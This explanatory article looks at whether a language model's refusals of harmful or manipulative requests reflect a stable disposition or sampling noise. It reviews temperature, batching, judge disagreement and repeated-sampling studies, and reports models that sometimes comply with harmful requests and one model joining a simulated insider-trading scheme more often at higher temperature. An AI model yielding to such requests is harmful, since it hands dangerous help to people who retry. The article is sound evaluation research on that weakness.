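# Is a language model's resistance to manipulation a stable disposition or sampling noise?

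## Why the same model can both resist and give in

A language model is a program that continues text. A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model that its developers have trained further to answer people, and part of that training aims to make it resist manipulation. The model should still refuse to help with a crime when the request is framed as a story. It should keep a correct answer when a user merely insists that the answer is wrong. When it works as an agent, reading web pages or emails on someone's behalf, it should ignore instructions that a third party has planted in them to redirect it, an attack known as prompt injection.

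Tests of resistance to manipulation often give mixed results. The same model, given exactly the same request twice, may refuse once and comply once. Either the refusal or the compliance could be a fluke, or the model may have no settled disposition to resist or comply. Which explanation is reasonable depends on where the variation comes from.

### From a prompt to a response

A language model holds no stored reply to each prompt. It takes in the prompt as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score for every token that could come next. A standard formula then turns the scores into probabilities:

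$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is a setting called the temperature. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until it draws a token that marks the end of the reply. This random drawing is called sampling.

Temperature flattens or sharpens a model's token probabilities without changing the model itself. Suppose a reply can start with only two tokens. At temperature 1, the token that opens a refusal has probability 0.9 and the one that opens a compliant answer has probability 0.1, so the odds are 9 to 1 in favor of refusal. At temperature 0.5 the odds become 81 to 1, and the probability of compliance falls to about 1.2 percent. At temperature 2 they shrink to 3 to 1, and the probability of compliance rises to 25 percent.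 At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the likeliest token instead, and the reply always opens with a refusal.

A number called the seed determines the whole sequence of random draws, so a run with the same seed and settings should in principle repeat exactly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes serving software that accepts a seed with each request, which makes runs repeatable even at temperatures above 0.

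Most commercial services can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0. In an experiment in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a large Qwen model answered one question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different texts. They were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". The differences came from rounding. Computers add numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can slightly change the sum, and that order depends on how many other users' requests the server is handling. When the lab kept the order constant, all 1,000 answers were identical. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that in models that reason at length before answering,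 a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of reasoning and a different final answer.

So a prompt has no single outcome. It has a probability of each possible reply, which is the product of the probabilities of the reply's tokens, each given the tokens before it. Add up the probabilities of all the replies that count as giving in and the result is the prompt's yield rate:

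$$y(x) = \sum_{r \in \text{yielding}} p(r \mid x)$$

A test that runs the prompt $x$ once gets one draw from this distribution. Estimating $y(x)$ takes many runs, and the estimate is for the model, temperature and system prompt used in those runs.

Testing at temperature 0 or with a fixed seed gives a steadier score, but for a setting that users may never encounter. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, points out that temperature 0 only hides the uncertainty. In the two-token example, the model would refuse every time at temperature 0, whether its chance of complying at temperature 1 was 49 percent or 2 percent. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls both methods brittle because they work only on the exact same model, and adds that lowering the temperature changes the average score as well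 as the noise.

### What manipulation and disposition mean

Philosophers have no agreed definition of manipulation. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sorts most proposals into those that treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure short of coercion. Each kind misses clear cases. Trickery accounts have trouble with nagging and peer pressure, which need no trick, and pressure accounts miss friendly lies, which put nobody under pressure. In 1978, Joel Rudinow combined the two by defining manipulation as either deceiving the target or playing on a supposed weakness of theirs. Moti Gorin has suggested that the common feature is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons.

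Drawing on both, a tester can define manipulation as an attempt to change what a model does through pressure, framing or deception instead of relevant reasons or evidence. This definition describes the attempt, so it applies whether or not the model has a mind. It also excludes legitimate influence, such as a user pointing out an arithmetic error that the model then corrects. To find out whether the manipulation had an effect, the tester needs a matched control, which is the same conversation with only the manipulative element removed or neutralised. If a model complies in 10 percent of samples both with and without a sob story, the sob story made no difference.

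A disposition, such as fragility, is a tendency to behave in a certain way under stated conditions. On the simplest analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), a thing is disposed to do M in condition C exactly when it would do M if C occurred. Taken strictly, this means one compliant answer would refute the claim that a model is disposed to refuse.

But the simple analysis has well-known counterexamples. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, but it survives a blow because the packing masks the disposition. David Lewis imagined the reverse, a sturdy styrofoam dish that mimics fragility because someone nearby hates the sound it makes when struck and tears it apart on hearing it. C. B. Martin described devices called finks, which add or remove a disposition at the moment of the test, like a gadget that makes a dead wire live just as something touches it.

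AI products have close parallels to all these cases. A separate filter that blocks harmful replies acts like packing foam around a fragile object, because the product doesn't give in even though the model inside it would. A model too weak to follow a complicated request can look resistant because it fails at the task. A router that switches to a more cautious model whenever a sensitive request arrives is roughly a fink, since the request itself triggers the change that prevents the product from giving in. Anyone crediting a model with resistance should first check which part of the system resisted.

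Other philosophers have dropped the all-or-nothing condition. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman hold that a thing is disposed to do M in conditions C if it would do M in a suitable proportion of the fully specified cases of C. Barbara Vetter's account also uses proportions. On these accounts, one thing can be more fragile than another, and a few exceptions don't rule out a disposition. An older distinction separates "surefire" dispositions from probabilistic ones, in which the underlying structure fixes only the chance of the outcome. The dispositions of a model sampled above temperature 0 are probabilistic.

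The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the main objection to talk of proportions is that nobody knows how to count or weigh the cases. For language models, this objection applies across prompts but not within a single prompt. Within a single prompt, the cases are the possible responses, weighted by their probability of being sampled, and the proportion is the rate at which the model gives in. Across prompts, there is no natural list of all manipulative prompts, so the proportion on which a model gives in depends on which prompts the tester happened to collect.

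Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, gave an early formal statement of what a trait could be in a language model. Their view is behaviourist, in that it looks only at inputs and outputs. Draw a batch of contexts from some distribution, let the model respond to each, and apply a function that maps the whole batch of context-response pairs to a score $s$. That score is the trait. For resistance, the function might be the share of manipulative prompts that the model refused. A model answering at random could get an impressive score by luck, so Ward and colleagues add a condition about consistency. Repeat the procedure to obtain scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$; the model exhibits trait $s$ consistently to the extent that the mean squared deviation

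$$\text{MSD}(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}(s_k - s)^2$$

is small. One of their experiments illustrates why the spread deserves attention as well as the average. When they filled the earlier part of a conversation with untruthful answers, GPT-4's average truthfulness did not change drastically, but its scores became much less consistent.

The definition gives one score to a whole batch, so when results are mixed, it cannot distinguish a model that wavers on every prompt from one that fails reliably on a few. In the experiments on beliefs and intentions, Ward and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and kept one fixed response per question. All the spread in scores therefore came from which questions were in each batch, and the average score alone determines the size of that spread. An average near 0 or 100 percent automatically gives a narrow spread, so consistency in this sense adds little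 evidence of steadiness beyond the average itself.

Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, requires much more. Following Aristotle, Zare understands character as a settled organisation of dispositions, and argues that good outputs are poor evidence of it because someone who acts well against inclination may do the same thing as someone who is inclined to act well. On this account, character also requires something like bodily stakes, a continuing memory and a self-model, which current language models lack at least in part. One can set those requirements aside and still accept Zare's point that a disposition worth relying on should survive perturbation, unfamiliar inputs and changed incentives. Repeating one prompt tests none of these, and psychologists have long argued over how far human traits persist across situations.

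### Three readings of a mixed result

Suppose a tester tries 100 manipulative prompts on a model, once each, and records 10 failures. The model may have a fixed level of resistance that the test measures poorly. It may have a real tendency to give in some of the time. Or it may reliably resist most of the prompts but respond to a few differently from one attempt to the next.

The case for measurement error is strongest for the labels. A judge, usually another language model, decides whether each reply counts as a refusal. Messing had three judge models repeatedly rate 141 replies to prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark, using several wordings of the judging instructions, and split up the resulting variance. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance in the average score, and disagreements between judges over particular replies for another 16.7 percent. Wording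 and repetition each contributed less than half a percent. About 94 percent of the ratings were "safe", and the variance was concentrated in the remaining borderline cases. Repeated ratings of a single reply still varied a lot, but this noise nearly vanishes from the average score because averaging divides it by the total number of ratings. The repetition figure also doesn't measure whether the tested models would have written the same text again, since the judges rated a fixed set of replies.

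If measurement error explained all the variation, results from repeating a prompt would scatter around one level, and their average would become more stable as samples and judges were added. Rewordings that kept the meaning would act like further repetitions, and pressure would not move the level away from that of the matched control. Measurement error can explain why a reply is labeled wrongly, but it is an odd explanation for differences between the replies themselves. If a model writes out harmful instructions in one sample of ten, the nine refusals do not make that reply a measurement error.

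The graded reading takes the yield rate itself as the property of interest. Repeat the prompt a thousand times on Monday and a thousand times on Tuesday, with nothing else changed, and the two shares should agree to within sampling error. Rewording should nudge the share up or down by modest amounts, and growing pressure should raise it by degrees on most prompts. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, supply mathematics that fits this picture, borrowed from the statistics of exam scores. In its simplest form, and applied to resistance, it reads

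$$P(\text{resist}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the strength of the tendency, $b$ is how much of it the situation demands, and $a$ is the steepness of the curve. With $a = 1$, raising the demand from one unit below the model's level to one unit above it lowers the chance of resisting from 73 to 27 percent.

With $a = 10$, the same step takes the chance from nearly 100 percent to nearly 0. This is the third reading, firm behaviour with a narrow undecided band. Most prompts would give the same outcome in every sample. A few, the boundary items, would have yield rates far from both 0 and 1, and would account for nearly all the flips between refusal and compliance. Rewording could tip boundary items either way but would not change the outcome for the others. Pressure would move the boundary, so prompts just on the safe side would give way abruptly, while those well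 inside it would hold. The graded reading and the undecided band are thus two ends of one scale of steepness, which a tester can estimate.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use a two-sided version of the curve because many tendencies can be too strong as well as too weak. This suits steadiness under a user's pushback, since a model that never changes an answer, even after a sound correction, has also failed. They found that tendencies estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, as one would hope of a real disposition. But they studied colour preference, risk aversion, extraversion and willingness to answer beyond one's knowledge, so whether resistance to manipulation is as predictable would have to be tested separately.

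### The same average from different models

Three models can have the same average yield rate of 10 percent across 100 prompts and still behave differently on individual prompts. Model A yields with probability 0.1 on each prompt. Model B always yields on 10 prompts and never on the other 90. Model C, an example of the undecided band, always yields on 5, never on 85, and half the time on the remaining 10.

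The tool for telling them apart is the law of total variance, which Wang writes, for a model's score $A$ on question $x$ with random seed $\epsilon$, as

$$\text{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[A] = \text{Var}_x\big[\text{E}_\epsilon[A]\big] + \text{E}_x\big[\text{Var}_\epsilon[A]\big]$$

The term with $\text{Var}_x$ on the outside measures how much the yield rate varies between prompts. The other term measures variation within a prompt, averaged over prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) had already applied the same split to language-model tests. For a yes-or-no outcome with yield rate $y$, the variance within a prompt is $y(1-y)$, which is 0.09 for model A and 0 for model B on every prompt.

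| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average yield rate | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Variance within prompts | 0.09 | 0 | 0.025 |
| Variance between prompts | 0 | 0.09 | 0.065 |
| Prompts expected to fail both of two samples | 1 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Prompts expected to fail at least once in ten samples | 65 | 10 | 15 |

The total is 0.09 in every column, so a test with one sample per prompt can hardly distinguish these models. If a prompt fails once, it fails again on a second sample with probability 0.1 on model A and probability 1 on model B. The chance that model A resists ten times in a row on a given prompt is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35 percent, so with ten samples per prompt it fails at least once on about 65 of the 100 prompts, while model B still fails on the same 10. This difference matters to attackers who can try again, and to developers, who can make a short list of model B's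 faults but not of model A's.

The proportions of the two kinds of variance in real scores differ from test to test. Wang compared pairs of models on common benchmarks, mostly in mathematics and coding, and found that the noise from sampling answers usually exceeded the noise from the choice of questions. This gives some idea of how much a single sample per question can miss, although these benchmarks don't test resistance to manipulation.

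### How much a clean record proves

Mixed results at least reveal that a model can fail. A run without failures is easier to over-read. If a prompt has yield rate $y$, the chance of $n$ clean samples in a row is $(1-y)^n$. The usual one-sided 95 percent bound is the yield rate at which such a run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

$$y_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a model resists in all 20 samples of a prompt, the 95 percent upper bound on its yield rate is about 14 percent. A model that gives in to a prompt one time in eight could still resist in all 20. Model A, which gives in 10 percent of the time on every prompt, would do so on about 12 of its 100 prompts. For larger $n$ the bound is close to $3/n$, so 100 samples without a yield are consistent with a yield rate of up to about 3 percent, and lowering the bound to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 such samples.

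The arithmetic assumes that the samples are independent and that the judge detects every compliant reply. Twenty runs with one fixed seed are in effect a single sample. A judge that misses half of the compliant replies doubles the bound from 14 to 28 percent.

How a tester spreads the samples across prompts also matters. If a model never yields in thirty samples on each of 100 prompts, the 3,000 samples bound its average yield rate over those prompts at 0.1 percent, but the bound for any single prompt is still 9.5 percent. For prompts outside the set, the repetitions may add nothing. Suppose a model resembles model B and is completely firm except on a small share of all possible prompts, where it always yields. Repeating a prompt then gives no new information, so 100 randomly drawn prompts with no yields can rule out a share above roughly 3 percent, whether the tester ran each prompt once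 or thirty times.

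## Repeating harmful requests across seeds and temperatures

Psychologists check a questionnaire by giving it to the same people twice, and call the agreement between the two results test-retest reliability. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) applies this idea to language models and calls it sampling stability, meaning how little a model's choices vary across separate runs of the same prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, December 2025, revised October 2026) measured something similar for harmful requests.

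Larsen gave 876 harmful requests from two standard test collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, to four open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. All four are small, with roughly 7 to 12 billion parameters (the values that training adjusts). Larsen added no attack text to the requests, so the results mostly show how the models behave when nobody is manipulating them, which is the baseline that any test of manipulation needs.

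Each model answered every request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1), which makes 70,080 responses in all. A judge model then labelled each response as a refusal, as partial compliance (limited help with caveats or warnings) or as compliance. Larsen's safety stability index for a prompt $p$ is the share of its responses that carry the commonest label:

$$\text{SSI}(p) = \frac{\max_c n_c}{N}$$

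Here $n_c$ is the number of responses with label $c$, and $N$ is 20. One request for copyrighted content drew 2 refusals, 11 partial compliances and 7 compliances, so its index is 11/20, or 0.55. Larsen counts a prompt as unstable when its index is below 0.8, and as flipping when at least one of the 20 labels differs from the others. The index measures only consistency, so a model that complied all 20 times would score 1.

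### Most requests never change outcome

The share of prompts that flipped ranged from 18 percent for Gemma to 28 percent for Qwen 3. The rest got the same label all 20 times.

Llama refused in 79.3 percent of its responses. If it had refused every prompt with that probability, only about 1 percent of the prompts would have drawn 20 refusals in a row ($0.793^{20}$), and nearly all the others would have flipped. Only 27 percent flipped. A uniform tendency to give in now and then, like model A's in the earlier example, can't produce this pattern, so the probability of refusal must differ greatly from prompt to prompt.

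Larsen's other counts give a rough picture of how compliance varies across model-prompt pairs. Four models and 876 prompts make 3,504 pairs, and 454 of them produced at least one full compliance in 20 responses. In 11.4 percent of pairs, full compliance was mixed with other outcomes. So about 87 percent of pairs never led to full compliance, 11 percent sometimes did, and 1 or 2 percent always did. This looks much more like model C, which has a firm majority and an undecided band. Some of the 87 percent may still have small yield rates, since 20 responses without full compliance are compatible with a rate of up to 14 percent.

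The share of prompts that flip depends heavily on how partial compliance is counted. When it is a third label, 24.9 percent of prompts flip on average across the models. The figure falls to 17.8 percent if partial compliance counts as compliance, and to 11.4 percent if it counts as refusal. More than half of the flipping prompts therefore moved only between refusal and partial compliance.

To isolate the effect of the seed, Larsen also counted flips among the five responses at each temperature. These are the percentages of prompts that flipped:

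| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 12.0 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 17.6 | 15.4 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 18.6 | 20.1 |
| 1.0 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 18.4 | 22.8 |

Much of the increase in flips came between temperatures 0 and 0.3. Because a single odd label among five counts as a flip, the average index fell only from 0.977 at temperature 0 to 0.942 at temperature 1, even as flips became more common. Compliance did not rise with flips. It was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0 percent, which Larsen suspects reflects less coherent answers rather than firmer refusals.

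### Copyright and other unclear cases

Larsen sorted the prompts into categories by keyword, and copyright requests were unstable far more often than the rest. The 112 copyright requests had an average index of 0.568, and 89 percent of them were unstable. Hacking requests averaged 0.862, with 22 percent unstable, and misinformation requests averaged 0.822, with 20 percent unstable. The 15 self-harm requests averaged 0.990, and none was unstable.

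The exact shares need some caution because they imply 132 unstable prompts (100 on copyright, 26 on hacking and 6 on misinformation), while no model had more than about 125 in the whole set. The keyword groups may overlap. Either way, copyright must account for most of the instability.

Larsen's explanation is that safety training gives clear guidance on self-harm but leaves it unclear whether reproducing copyrighted text is harmful at all. That is plausible, though the study didn't test it. The copyright cases may also have been unclear to the judge, since it is hard to say whether a small model has complied if it tries to recite a page of a novel and gets most of it wrong.

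Larsen also found that prompts with higher compliance rates were less stable in every model (rank correlations between −0.47 and −0.70), and interprets this as wavering on borderline requests. Part of the correlation follows from how the stability index is defined. When a model refuses most prompts every time, a prompt with some compliant responses nearly always has mixed labels, which lower its index.

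### How far one sample can be trusted

Most safety benchmarks run each prompt once. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen checked how often a single response has the same label as the majority of that prompt's responses. This rate equals the average index, because a prompt's index is the chance that a randomly chosen response has the most common label. The rate is 98.7 percent at temperature 0, 95.1 percent at 0.3, 92.8 percent at 0.7 and 90.3 percent at 1. With all temperatures pooled, the rate is 92.5 percent for one response, 95.1 percent for the majority of three and 97.8 percent for the majority of ten.

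These figures overstate how well a single sample predicts whether a model will hold up, because they compare that sample with a majority vote, which discards how often the model gives in. If a prompt gets 14 refusals and 6 compliances, the majority label is refusal, so a single refusal counts as correct even though the model gives in 30 percent of the time. At a fixed temperature, the majority also comes from only five responses.

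### How much of the variation comes from the judge

A flip is a change of label, and a label can change because the judge wavered. Larsen used two judges, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and had both label about 35,000 responses from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They agreed on 89.1 percent. But most responses were refusals, so two judges handing out labels at random in the same proportions would already have agreed on about 71 percent. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

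$$\kappa = \frac{0.891 - 0.712}{1 - 0.712} = 0.62$$

A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Most of the disagreements were in the same direction. Of the 2,915 responses that the Claude judge labelled as compliance, the Llama judge labelled 940 as refusals, and the reverse happened only 6 times. A steady difference in strictness changes the estimated yield rate and which prompts look borderline, but it doesn't make either judge's own labels inconsistent.

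When Larsen kept only the responses on which both judges agreed, the flip rate for these two models fell from 26.8 to 17.5 percent. As Larsen notes, this filter also removes replies that really are borderline, and it keeps any errors the judges share. The drop therefore should not be attributed simply to judge noise.

A cleaner check uses prompts for which a model wrote exactly the same text all five times at temperature 0, so any flip must come from the judge. The Claude judge gave mixed labels to 1 of 643 such prompts for Llama, but to 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5. At least 9 of Qwen's 81 flips at temperature 0 were therefore judge noise. If the judge was equally inconsistent on Qwen's other prompts, which is unknown, the number would be about 51, well over half. The same calculation for Llama gives one or two flips out of about 45. The judge is therefore unlikely to explain Llama's rise from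 5.1 to 23.6 percent, but Qwen's figure for temperature 0 is much less reliable.

The Claude judge ran at its default temperature of 1, which probably contributed to the noise. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, found that a safety-testing tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute used the same default because it called its judge without setting a temperature. Items near the pass mark passed in some runs and failed in others, with up to about 50 percent disagreement over 20 identical runs. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. In 690 calls to models from two providers, results for 1 or 2 of 7 borderline items still changed, even when Tamba forced the judge to take the most likely token every time. Because all seven items were borderline, this isn't the error rate for a whole benchmark. Tamba adds that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer offer a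 temperature setting, so testers can't lower it.

*Safer or Luckier?* (2025) traces such changes to pairs of responses that the judge rated about equally. When asked to pick the safer response in these pairs, some judges changed their vote between runs at temperature 0. Judges therefore seem to be inconsistent on borderline responses, which are likely to be the ones a model produces when its own answers vary between runs.

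Noise in a judge's labels affects average scores less than flip rates, because one stray label is enough to count a prompt as flipped. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) had a judge score 30 replies five times at each of three temperatures. The typical spread of a reply's scores grew from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 1.01 at temperature 1, but the average scores tracked the correct ranking equally well at all three temperatures. This fits Messing's finding that repeated judging hardly affects a benchmark's average.

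### Hardware and batching

Seeds have no effect at temperature 0, so any difference between two responses from the same model to the same prompt comes from the hardware or software running the model. Llama gave identical texts across all five runs for 73.4 percent of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 for only 17.6 percent. Most of Qwen's variation didn't affect the label, which changed on only 9.2 percent of prompts. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Across repeats of whole runs at temperature 0, between 12 and 58 percent of the responses were identical, but only 1.0 to 4.3 percent of the verdicts changed, and the changes in the two directions nearly cancelled out.

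The likely cause is batching, the processing of several requests together, which produces the rounding differences described earlier. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026), a workshop paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, examines how batching affects refusals. In its paired design, the same model receives the same prompt at temperature 0 under two or more batch conditions, and ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions serve as a comparison.

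In the first experiment, on three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, safety labels changed in 0.51 percent of cases and labels on the ordinary questions in 0.14 percent, which suggested that refusals were especially fragile. Kadadekar then read 63 of the apparent changes, judged only 17 to be real, and attributed the other 73 percent to errors by the automatic scorer, such as mislabeling a reworded refusal. This lowers the estimated rate for safety labels to about 0.16 percent. The corrected figure is somewhat uncertain because only one person reviewed the changes, but the review is strong evidence that automatic scoring can overstate how often refusals change.

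The asymmetry disappeared in an extension to 15 models. Safety labels changed about as often as the others, and more changes went from compliance to refusal (159) than from refusal to compliance (81). The share of safety labels that flipped ranged from 0 to 2.39 percent across models, and the best predictor of a model's rate was how often its text changed at all. The extension used automatic scoring without the manual correction, so the true rates may well be lower.

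Kadadekar also reran 55 cases that had flipped before. With standard software, 22 of them flipped again. With software that keeps the calculations the same regardless of the batch, none flipped and all the texts stayed the same. This shows that batch-dependent calculations caused the flips for these small models on this hardware.

These rates are far below Larsen's 5 to 12 percent at temperature 0, but the two aren't directly comparable. Larsen's rate counts a prompt if any of its five labels differs, sorts responses into three categories instead of two, and includes the judge's noise. Batching can change the outcome for a prompt that is already borderline, but its effect is much too weak to explain the flips at higher temperatures.

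### A hundred samples per prompt

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) used fewer prompts and far more repetitions. The method is named after the stress tests engineers run on electronic parts to expose rare faults quickly. Broadwater tested GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B on about 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories in the AIR-BENCH benchmark. A shallow test took three samples per prompt at temperature 0. The stress test took 100 samples per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8.

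In the shallow test, Gemma and GPT-OSS looked almost equally safe, with scores of 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1. In the stress test at the same temperature, Gemma failed in 19.5 percent of responses and GPT-OSS in 7.8 percent. Broadwater concludes that shallow testing can hide large differences in reliability.

The numbers don't fully support that conclusion. Taking more samples makes an average more precise but doesn't change its expected value. The shallow score is 1 for a safe response, 0.5 for one that never clearly refuses, and 0 for a harmful or garbled one. On that scale, the labels from the 100-sample test average about 0.88 for Gemma and 0.92 for GPT-OSS. Three samples per prompt, with the same prompts and temperature, should have given nearly the same scores. Something other than the number of samples must have differed between the two tests, perhaps the judging.

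The definition of failure is also very broad. It includes gibberish, which made up most of GPT-OSS's failures, and any reply to a harmful request that lacks an explicit refusal, even if it contains nothing dangerous. If only harmful content counts, Gemma failed in 5.4 percent of responses and GPT-OSS in 1.3 percent. If missing refusals count as well, the rates are 19.5 and 1.7 percent. Gemma does worse on every definition, but the factor ranges from 2.5 to 11.

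Repetition reveals which prompts can fail. For all four models, the share of prompts with no failures was lower in the stress test. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) focuses on the gap between a prompt's early results and its underlying failure rate. Broadwater found that the estimates stabilized after roughly 20 to 50 samples per prompt.

Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.8 barely changed the average failure rate of three of the models and lowered GPT-OSS's from about 8 to about 3 percent. Together with Larsen's compliance figures, this suggests that on plain requests a higher temperature makes the outcomes of individual prompts less consistent without making the model comply more often overall.

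### What is known about frontier models

No experiment as large as Larsen's seems to exist for the strongest commercial models, and Larsen lists larger models as an open question. The evidence on commercial models comes from studies that repeated a few prompts for other purposes.

The most useful study is *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), which tested 19 mostly leading models on biological research requests. As a check, it included 15 requests that any well-behaved model should refuse, and ran each five times per model at temperature 0.7. Seven models refused all 75 times: four Claude models, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused 72 times, Qwen3 Next 80B 36 times and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite 34 times. Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused once.

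With 75 refusals out of 75, the 95 percent upper bound on the average yield rate across these prompts is about 4 percent. For any single prompt, with five refusals out of five, the bound is 45 percent. All the Claude refusals came from a content filter in Anthropic's service, so they don't show what the models would have done without it. The totals in the middle are also ambiguous. For example, Qwen's 36 refusals could come from refusing some of the time on all 15 requests or from refusing every time on about half of them.

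Temperature can strongly affect how some large models behave. *Low Temperature Evaluations* (Henselmans and Prinzhorn, 2025) tested six models in a scenario that invited them to take part in insider trading. The Claude and GPT models almost never did so at any temperature. DeepSeek's rate rose from about 3 percent at temperature 0 to about 50 percent at 0.5, while Mistral's fell as the temperature increased. Repeated runs at temperature 0 differed by 3 to 10 percentage points, far less than the effect of temperature on DeepSeek. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026), a later paper from the same group, puts the largest effect of temperature at 48 points. On a scenario like this one, a test at temperature 0 would have made DeepSeek look nearly safe. This is only one scenario, though, and it may be close to the boundary where DeepSeek starts to take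 part but far from Claude's.

Commercial models do have boundary items, which they refuse in some runs and answer in others. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) asked models to score a pseudoscientific statement about human genetics. GPT-5.1 Chat refused in 6 of 20 runs on one occasion and in 3 of 20 on another, a difference small enough to be chance. Even at temperature 0, it refused in some runs and gave a score of about 17 in others. Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 runs on the web but returned a score of 25 every time through the API. Repeating the request through only one of these interfaces would have made the model's response look like a settled trait.

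## Where in a response the outcome is decided

Ordinary sampling never revises a token, so one unlikely token at the start of a reply can change the probabilities of all the tokens that follow.

Refusals are especially sensitive to the first token because most of them begin the same way. According to *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), when Llama 3.1 8B answered questions about dangerous knowledge, the token "I" (as in "I can't") opened the large majority of refusals and almost none of the compliant answers. About 59 percent of the other replies opened with "The" or "To".

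Suppose a refusal opening has probability 0.9. One percent of the replies with this opening still end up giving in, and 95 percent of the replies with any other opening do. The yield rate is then

$$y = 0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.95 = 0.104$$

The first draw, out of perhaps several hundred in a response, accounts for about 85 percent of the variation in the outcome. The variance is $y(1-y)$, or about 0.093, before that draw and averages 0.014 after it.

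An early token doesn't always matter this much. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that the first token also steers the rest of the reply on problems with a correct answer, but that even first tokens a model ranked 19th or 20th could lead to the right solution. With harmful requests, different openings more often lead to different outcomes, since few replies that start with an apology go on to give instructions.

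### Refusals at high temperature

In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) measured how often models still refuse when a higher temperature makes unlikely openings more common. They gave seven open models 2,650 prompts, about half of which called for a refusal. Each model answered each prompt once at temperature 0 and ten times at each of three higher temperatures. For the prompts that a model had refused at temperature 0, they counted how many of its higher-temperature replies were still coherent refusals.

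At temperature 2, an average of 91.9 percent were. The lowest figure was 84 percent, for Qwen3.8 27B on one of the three prompt collections. Ten samples per prompt reveal more failures. This table gives the percentage of refused prompts that drew at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples:

| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 | Temperature 2 with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.2 | 25.1 | 11.9 |
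| Qwen3.5 9B | 10.9 | 20.6 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 14.2 | 28.4 | 6.3 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 10.5 | 20.3 | 4.7 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 16.9 | 38.2 | 5.9 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 6.8 | 14.5 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2 | 15.6 | 2.0 |

As in Larsen's experiment, a minority of prompts produced most of the changes. At temperature 1, about 5.5 percent of Qwen2.5's replies to these prompts were no longer coherent refusals. If every prompt had carried that risk, about 43 percent of them would have lost a refusal at least once in ten samples, compared with the 17 percent that drew a non-refusal. (The 5.5 percent includes garbled replies and the 17 percent doesn't, but garbling should be rare at temperature 1.)

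The results also depend on a filter that removes the least likely tokens before each draw. With its default filter, Llama produced garbled text in nearly every reply at temperature 2, so Howard and colleagues used a different filter for that model.

Their remedy needs no retraining and relies on refusals beginning in similar ways. Of Qwen2.5's 91 refusals of harmful prompts in one collection, 87 began "I'm sorry, but I". The software first generates up to three tokens at temperature 0 and compares them with a list of refusal openings. If they match one, it continues at temperature 0 and returns the refusal. Otherwise, it discards them and samples a reply at the high temperature as usual. This raised the share of preserved refusals from 91.9 to 98.3 percent and added 2 to 4 percent to the typical waiting time for other replies. Most of the remaining failures involved refusals whose opening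 wasn't on the list.

The remedy preserves whatever the model does at temperature 0, including refusals of harmless requests, and it adds no protection where the model already complies. It doesn't make the model more inclined to refuse, but it makes refusals more reliable where a refusal is already the most likely opening. For a prompt with just two possible openings, the user now always gets a refusal if the refusal opening has probability 0.51, but if it has probability 0.49, the software samples as before and the model still refuses about half the time.

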